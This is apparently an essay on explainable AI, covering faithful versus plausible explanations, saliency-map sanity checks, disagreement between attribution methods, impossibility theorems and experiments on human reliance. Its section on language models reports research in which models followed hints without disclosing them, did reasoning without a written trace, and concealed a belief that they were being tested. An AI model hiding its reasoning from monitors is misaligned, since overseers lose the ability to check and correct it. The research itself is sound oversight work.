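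That test is explicit and discrete, and two inspectors would usually agree on the result. But the formula with F1 and F2 also passes, because any analyst can calculate it. The bank would therefore have to require that analysts can also say what each input measures. A test for applicants would need different questions and a different pass mark. Until someone writes one, an applicant whose bank has passed the analysts' test knows that other people understand the model but still has to ask one of them why the bank refused the loan.

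## When an explanation is faithful to the system it explains

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model did, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf because of snow in the picture, and a separate program is used to find the parts of the picture that led to the mistake. If the program marks the snow, its explanation is faithful, though some people will suspect a fault in the program. Most people would find it plausible if the program marked the dog's teeth instead, but that explanation would be false.

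People judge an explanation's plausibility by what they already believe, so they cannot use it to determine whether the model reasons as they would, which intrinsic trust depends on. The false explanation about teeth would suggest to them that the model does reason as they would, and experiments would be needed to find out whether users would notice the error.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and short explanations are usually less faithful. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) report Anders Søgaard's proposal to look for the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its discrepancy from the model. They suggest that someone debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation, while someone deciding whether to trust a prediction would usually prefer one that is easier to understand.

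### The missing record

To check whether an explanation is faithful, someone would need a record of the model's real reasons that did not come from an explanation method, just as an accountant needs receipts to check a summary of a company's spending. There usually isn't such a record. Even a log of every multiplication does not show which inputs mattered. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. They also quote a complaint that developers choose a property, build a method to optimise it, and then judge other methods by the same property.

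Researchers have found partial substitutes. One is to test explanation methods on models whose important inputs are known in advance. Another, called "Remove and Retrain", deletes the inputs that an explanation rates highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it does. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that neither is generally available in practice, because people use explanation methods on models whose important inputs they don't know, and often without access to the model.

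### One credit limit, three explanations

Explanations can differ even when everyone understands the model. Suppose a bank sets a customer's credit limit at the smaller of two caps, one based on income and the other on collateral (property the bank could seize if the customer did not repay). If the income cap is €2,000 and the collateral cap is €1,000, the limit is €1,000. Three common explanation methods divide responsibility for this limit differently.

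Shapley values, which come from game theory, average how much each input adds to the output across every order in which the inputs could be introduced. In the baseline, both caps are zero. Whichever of income and collateral is introduced first leaves the limit at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each input adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so each gets 0.5.

The second method, gradient times input, measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly and multiplies that rate by the input's value. A slightly higher income cap would leave the limit at 1, so income scores 0 × 2 = 0. A slightly higher collateral cap would raise the limit by the same amount, so collateral scores 1 × 1 = 1.

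The third method removes one input at a time. Removing either income or collateral would lower the limit from 1 to 0, so the method assigns 1 to each.

| Method | Income | Collateral | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | How can we share out the whole limit between the inputs, starting from nothing? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | Which input would change the limit if it changed slightly, scaled by its size? |
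| Removing one input | 1 | 1 | How much of the limit would the customer lose without this input? |

All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions. A customer who wants a higher limit needs the second answer, because more collateral would raise the limit and more income would not, at least until the collateral cap reaches 2. A bank employee who wants to know what would happen if the customer lost their income needs the third. The Shapley values suit someone who has to account for the whole limit exactly once, since they add up to 1, while the figures from removing inputs add up to 2. Using the answer to one question to answer another can mislead people. For example, a customer who learns that income contributed 0.5 might work longer hours to raise the limit, even though more income would not raise it.

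The question an explanation answers also depends on the baseline. If the bank compares this customer with one whose caps are both 1.5, the Shapley values are 0 for income and −0.5 for collateral. The same method gave the inputs equal credit under the earlier baseline, but now attributes the whole shortfall to collateral.

An explanation may also be faithful to what a program outputs without being faithful to how the program works. One program could find the credit limit by comparing the two caps and discarding the larger. Another could add the caps, subtract their difference and halve the result, which gives (2 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 1. The explanation "It discards the larger cap" describes the steps of the first program but not the second. The attributions in the table are the same for both programs because they depend only on how outputs vary with inputs.

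*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* proposes that developers of explanation methods, like developers of models, should provide contracts stating when people can and cannot trust an explanation. For gradient times input, such a contract could state that the method covers only small changes. The customer could then see that a 0 for income does not mean they could do without an income.

### Maps that ignore the model

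A saliency map is a feature attribution for a picture. It highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most, and people are often satisfied if it highlights the object they would have looked at. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that do not depend on how a map looks. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

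A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values along the way, failed. Its maps hardly changed in the first test even when every weight was random. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its relation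 to the original almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, produces very similar pictures.

A faithful map must pass these tests, since a map that would look the same for any network cannot explain a particular one. Passing is not enough, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the first test on a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights were changed. The paper took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the model.

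A failure can be ambiguous as well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first test depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, and a sound method would produce similar maps for both. The researchers therefore made pictures with multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so it passed. This result weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but the warning about judging maps by eye still applies.

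### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One interviewee described a refused loan for which the first explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the second counted it against the refusal.

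The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including the COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants and the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share three inputs, the score is 0.6. A stricter measure also requires each shared input to have the same rank. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this measure. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had twenty inputs, than on COMPAS, which had seven.

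Feature agreement for COMPAS was somewhat higher than scores on the stricter measures, but this is weak evidence of real agreement because any two lists of five inputs out of seven must share at least three. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.6, and two lists chosen at random would score about 0.71 on average.

On COMPAS, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. But neither of the first two methods agreed with either of the second two. This is the pattern to expect if much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things, because the first two measure how sensitive the output is to each input and the other two measure how much each input contributed. Krishna and colleagues suggest another cause: complex models are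 harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways. Their measures cannot separate the two causes.

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Someone who doesn't know what each method measures cannot tell whether a difference between explanations is harmless or an error.

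*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could help if it produces a simpler model. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, the three methods in the credit limit example would all multiply each weight by its input and give the same answer. But the bank would be changing its model to suit the explanations and would still not know which explanation of the old model was right.

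### Impossibility results

Several mathematical results show that no improvement in technique can give attributions every property people want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. The refused applicant's attributions have this property, since −0.03, −0.13 and +0.02 add up to −0.14, which is 0.41 minus 0.55. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

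An example with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose two credit models look only at the debt ratio:

| Debt ratio | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (baseline) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 (applicant) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.42 − 0.55 = −0.13 for both models. But an applicant who cuts the ratio to 0.42 gains 0.02 under model A and loses 0.02 under model B. Someone who sees only the −0.13 can't tell which model produced it.

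The theorem generalises this to many inputs and rests on two main assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood of the applicant, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition. Then for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the class has both. Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence for anyone who tries to infer behaviour from an attribution:

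specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it is absent, each measured on the model where it is lowest. If an analyst's rule guarantees a 0.8 probability of detecting harmful debt reductions, it can guarantee at most a 0.2 probability of clearing harmless ones, which is no better than guessing.

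This is a worst-case result about someone who knows only the attribution. It does not apply to linear models, and banks do not choose their models from the class at random, so real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs near the case, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The networks were small by current standards, though the proof gives no reason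 to expect larger ones to be easier to interpret.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They argue that a value near zero does not support that conclusion.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input does, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5 percent change in one input can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five random trials would detect this with probability at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, with no false alarms. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This method also reduces the ground-truth problem, because although there may be no record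 of why the model gave a score, anyone who can run the model can find out what it would do with a different input.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that two other desirable properties, recourse and robustness, conflict. An explanation provides recourse if it points to a change that the person can make and that would give them a good enough result. It is robust if a small change in the person's data never makes the explanation change abruptly. They showed that for any measure of a good result that depends only on the model's outputs, and under mild conditions on what people can change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

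Suppose a bank approves only loans with terms of at most 12 months or at least 36 months, and applicants can change their requested term by at most 15 months. Someone who asked for 20 months can succeed only by choosing a shorter term, and someone who asked for 28 only by choosing a longer one. Between 21 and 27 months, either direction works. If the advice changes smoothly from "shorter" to "longer" as the requested term increases, it has to pass through "no change" somewhere in that range, and an applicant at that point gets no help even though they could have had the loan. Advice that always helps therefore has to switch abruptly from "shorter" to "longer", so two people whose requests differ by a day may get opposite advice.

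Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they are the ones that change abruptly between similar cases. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. They also suggest getting around the theorem by giving people several options. In the example, the bank could tell every applicant in the middle range that either 12 or 36 months would do. The conflict does not arise for simple models such as linear ones, but adding a squared term can cause it.

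*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The main assumption is that several models fit the data about equally well but rely on different inputs. For instance, if income and monthly spending rise and fall together, a bank's model may rely mostly on income after one training run and mostly on spending after the next. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the bank retrains, even if hardly any decisions change.

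These results concern explainers who are trying to be accurate. A model's owner may have reasons to mislead, especially in a dispute. Fokkema and colleagues cite studies showing that people can manipulate post hoc explanations and use them to hide a bias. A model can depend on an attribute such as race while its explanations give that attribute little weight. An auditor who sees only the explanations cannot rule this out, so the auditor needs access to the model.

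### Agreement in place of ground truth

Since nobody can check most explanations against the real reasons, Schuster and Boge propose checking them against each other. They take the idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is less likely to come from any one of those weaknesses. They set out two criteria:

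- Explanatory robustness: different methods with the same goal give the same explanation for the same model or decision, and different explanations for different ones.
- Explanation method robustness: a single method gives similar explanations for similar models or decisions, and different explanations for different ones.

Each method has to meet the second criterion before anyone compares it with others. Schuster and Boge also write the criteria as inequalities. In simplified notation, two methods E₁ and E₂ agree about a decision z if

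d( E₁(z), E₂(z) ) < ε

where d measures the distance between explanations, after converting them to a common form, and ε is the largest difference that counts as agreement. They leave ε to the context, so two auditors who choose different values could reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of explanations.

The proposal is stronger than a call for consensus because it also requires explanations to differ when decisions differ. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a default on file at either of two credit bureaus, and an applicant has the same default at both. Methods that delete one record at a time will all assign zero importance to each record, because the other is enough for a refusal. But they would also assign zeros for an approved applicant with a clean record. Identical explanations for opposite decisions violate the second criterion and reveal the problem. Schuster and Boge interpret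 the findings of Adebayo and colleagues similarly, as cases where a method gave the same explanation for a trained network and a random one.

However, methods can meet both criteria and still be wrong. If an error in the bank's records swapped the column names for debt ratio and time at address, every explanation program would give each input the other's name. The programs would still agree with each other, and they would give similar applicants similar explanations and different applicants different ones, but every explanation would attribute the decision to the wrong input. The criteria concern only the distances between explanations, which don't change when the same two labels are swapped in all of them. Levins's argument requires independent lies, and methods that share data, software or assumptions are not independent.

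Methods can also disagree when each is right, as the credit limit example shows. Schuster and Boge can reply that their first criterion covers only methods with the same goal, and that Shapley values and gradients have different goals. That answers the objection, but it means people must first settle what each method is for. Their main example of failed robustness is that SHAP and LIME rarely agree, but those methods also measure different things. Once people have settled on a question about what the model would do, they can often answer it by running the model instead of comparing explanations.

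The result of Fokkema and colleagues is harder to answer. Two applicants who ask for loans of just under and just over 24 months are similar, so the second criterion requires similar explanations. If the bank tells each of them the nearest term that would be approved, the first will hear 12 months and the second 36. Both explanations are correct and useful, but they are not similar, so the method that produced them fails the second criterion.

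Schuster and Boge offer their criteria as necessary conditions and accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. The studies they cite show that explanations which fail the criteria are less trustworthy, but Schuster and Boge acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness. To find out, researchers would have to test explanation methods on models whose correct explanations they already know.

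### Reasons that language models write for themselves

A language model can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences without a separate explanation method. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A bank using such a model could send a refused applicant a fluent paragraph attributing the refusal to their debts. But the model generates that paragraph as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the paragraph describes the calculation behind the refusal.

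Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' explanations were faithful by giving them hints whose influence could be detected. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

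The omissions matter, although these models are now old and leaving out a hint is different from inventing a reason. If a loan model based its decision on an applicant's surname, an explanation that discussed debt but left out the surname would be useless to an auditor, even if every sentence in it were true.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it, because some of the calculation then has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the method misses some cases and that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 supports the second warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release,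 reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed only 6-minute problems. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can do much more of its work without leaving a written trace, and deciding on a personal loan probably takes less reasoning than one of these 40-minute problems. The result does not show that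 the reasoning the model does write is false.

If the text leaves things out, researchers can look inside the model instead. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

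*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation, a list of the model's internal numbers, into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods.

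The reconstruction provides a check that most explanations lack, since a description with no information about the activation would be useless to the second copy. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. The second copy could in principle reconstruct an activation from wording that means something different to a human reader. A model may also represent something without using it. For example, the tool can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender from the context. In a lending model, that would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show that gender affected the decision. To find out, an auditor would have to change the applicant's apparent gender, or the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the decision changed.

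## What explanations do to people's reliance in experiments

A faithful explanation may not help its reader decide when to follow the model. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people advice from a computer, with or without an explanation, and record how they use it. The usual hypothesis is that explanations make people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. If so, a loan officer who sees the reasons for a model's refusals should accept the sound refusals and question the rest. Following the model when it is wrong is called overreliance, and ignoring it when it is right is called underreliance.

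### Agreement, accuracy and stated trust

An explanation can make people more accurate without making them any better at spotting errors. Suppose a loan officer approves or refuses 100 applications with advice from a model, and explanations make the officer follow the model more often:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 80% | 90% |
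| Follows the model when it is wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Officer's accuracy if the model is right in 80 cases | 74% | 78% |
| Officer's accuracy if the model is right in 50 cases | 65% | 60% |

With the better model and explanations, the officer gets 72 cases right by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, four more in total than without explanations. But overreliance has risen from 50 to 70 percent, and the officer is worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. When the model is right only half the time, the same change in behaviour means the officer gets five fewer cases right. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers may therefore conclude that explanations improved people's judgement when they only made people more compliant.

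Many experiments ask participants how much they trust the system and measure neither reliance nor accuracy. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, objects that researchers usually treat a higher rating as a success without knowing whether the model is trustworthy. Ratings also often don't match what people do. Miller recommends varying how good the machine is and giving participants a task with a measurable result, something to lose, and a choice about whether to rely on the machine. In one design, participants get to know a good agent and a poor one, then choose which will do each new task before they see its answer. If they saw the answer first, they might agree with it only because they had already reached it themselves.

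Experiments can also separate agreement from influence by asking people for their own estimates before showing them the advice. Weight of advice is how far people move after seeing the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a model values a flat at $1,000,000, someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who says $990,000 both before and after ends up closer to the model but has a weight of advice of 0.

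### Explanations that reassure

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. An automated aid gave its own verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Students given an explanation of why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

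The explanation prevented disuse, but it did so regardless of how good the aid was. Students probably took it to mean that the errors were understandable exceptions. To improve their reliance, it would have had to help them recognise slides where the aid was likely to fail.

Even an explanation without any information may reassure people. The psychologist Ellen Langer found in the 1970s that people were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with a program that recommended meals. The 30 participants received real explanations, empty ones or none, and stated trust was similar for the real and empty explanations. Thirty people are too few to establish that the effects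 were equal, and the participants' stated trust may not have affected what they would have eaten. But the result is a good reason to compare explanations with empty text of the same length as well as with no text.

### Transparent models and unusual flats

An interpretable model removes the risk that an explanation misreports the model, so it gives the hypothesis a fairer test. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its output. All of them saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented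 the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Yet on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque model with eight features. They relied on it too little, since their own estimates were less accurate than the model's. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights overrelied on the model more, correcting it less than people who did not see them.

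Participants reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment, which closely replicated the first but with prices lowered to typical American levels.

The remaining experiments suggest why seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the third, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes as well as anyone else. In the fourth, people who saw the weights again did worse, but the difference essentially disappeared when participants were warned that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude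 that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the flat itself. This fits the first two experiments, in which people did worst when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model, the condition that presented the most information.

The warning gave information about the case and none about the model, but people could work out from it that a price might be wrong. The weights were useful to the researchers, however, who designed the misleading flats after seeing how much an extra bathroom raised the model's price. An auditor with time to look for such faults may benefit from the same display that distracts someone pricing one flat after another.

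### Teams whose members are equally good

When Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, they found that the AI was usually much better than the people. These are some of their examples, including the experiments on flats:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
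| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Predicting income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

People did better with the AI than alone, but the AI would have done even better on its own. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, as it does for the loan officer with the better model.

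Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for an answer to the logic questions.

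In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence in its answer. They often made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out.

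A pilot study with beer reviews shows how explanations can lead to overreliance. When the AI highlighted only the words that supported its answer, a reader could stop at an enthusiastic first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting words for both answers reduced overreliance, but participants did worse overall than those who saw highlights for only one answer. The researchers then explained both answers only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

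These results count against the hypothesis more strongly than the studies of flats do, because the design left people plenty of errors to catch. They do not rule out every kind of explanation. Highlighting shows readers which words influenced the model, but they still have to read the review to find out whether it is positive.

### Thinking first and the cost of checking

One way to reduce overreliance is to change when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", or designing a program so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Its 199 participants chose changes to the ingredients of meals with help from an AI. Depending on the design, they had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, participants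 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

Cognitive forcing is based on the assumption that people overrely on AI because they do not engage with its answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage by weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If using an explanation to check the answer is as much work as doing the task, people will accept the answer and skip the explanation.

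In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the AI's answer without one took much more effort. A maze suits this test because following a route that someone has already drawn takes less work than finding one. Explanations that were hard to understand helped less. Offering people more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

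A simplified version of the argument can be written as an inequality. An officer has reason to check a recommendation if

p × L > c

where p is the officer's estimate of the probability that the model is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose p is 0.10, L is €500 and checking takes €60 worth of time. The expected benefit is €50, so the officer does not check. If an explanation reduces the cost of checking to €30, checking becomes worthwhile.

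But an explanation can change p as well as c. If it sounds so sensible that the officer now puts the probability of error at 0.05, the expected benefit of checking falls to €25 and the officer again accepts the recommendation unchecked. The officer has less reason to check, even though the model is no more accurate and checking costs less than before. This would account for both sets of results. Highlighted words in a beer review may reassure readers while leaving them nearly as much to read, whereas a drawn route makes a wrong answer much easier to detect.

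### Explanations from language models

Explanations from language models are fluent and argue for an answer, so they may persuade people more than highlighted words do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies.

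An inconsistency is an easy sign of error to spot because the reader needs no other information. The effect of sources is harder to interpret. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants in this experiment opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and that the researchers had selected sources with correct information. Readers may have reacted more to the presence of a credible source than to its contents. That reaction would not protect them from a model that cites a respectable page for a claim the page does not make.

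Warren and colleagues asked 208 participants to judge eight claims that fact-checkers had investigated, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents the verdict was based on without leaving the page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only an added sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. The model was wrong about half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using its verdict and doing more research.

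| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly affect reliance, stated trust or confidence. The gap between the first two rows, which reflects how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, was 37 to 39 points in every group. However, the explanations did reduce how much people read, as many participants who had one left at least one document closed. Some participants used the documents to check the explanation, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic that way.

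Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. The results fit that suggestion, but every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show that access prevented overreliance. The study also cannot show whether explanations improve joint accuracy, because participants could ask for more research without penalty, and doing so left open whether they would have reached the right answer.

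The experiment also happened to test empty explanations. Participants in the group without explanations said they had used "the AI explanation" in 34 percent of their decisions, although it only repeated the verdict and percentage they could already see.

Across all participants in the study, those who reported more trust relied on the AI more, with a correlation of 0.43. Within each of the three groups, however, Warren and colleagues report negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. Correlations can reverse like this when groups have very different averages, but these groups differed little in trust or reliance. Participants with less trust used the documents more, and those with more trust used the explanations more.

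### Telling people about a system's limits

A developer could warn people in advance about where a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the output of an AI system that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Each of the 15 cases came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a saliency map. Before seeing the cases, participants received one of five introductions. The most informative one included a confident and an uncertain prediction and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result.

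Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration by comparing these ratings with several measures of the system's performance. Examples of good or bad predictions had little effect. Compared with the shortest introduction, the one about limitations significantly changed the calibration of case-by-case trust in three of six analyses, but it did not reliably change trust in the system as a whole. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants never learned the true diagnoses and so had little to learn from.

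Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for an average of 31 percent of the variation in the calibration of case-by-case trust, and the introductions added about 3 percent. But this comparison exaggerates how much people noticed the differences in performance. Most of the performance measures differed between sets, so the gap between trust and performance would have differed even if everyone had given every prediction the same rating. The set accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

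The ratings also show the weakness of questionnaires. Participants rated how far they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. Correlations between their answers ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so they apparently treated the three as nearly the same question. Nobody had to act on a prediction, so the study did not test whether the warning would have changed anyone's decision to see a doctor.

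### Experts who can switch the AI off

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experts on a task they cared about. Nine teams, 23 experienced trivia players in all, competed in 24 games, and each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions an AI could answer without consulting the players, and a wrong answer could lose the team points, but the players could mute it in advance. On other questions the players agreed on their own answer, saw the AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. The experiment recorded both whether players let an AI answer without checking it first and how they used advice they could inspect.

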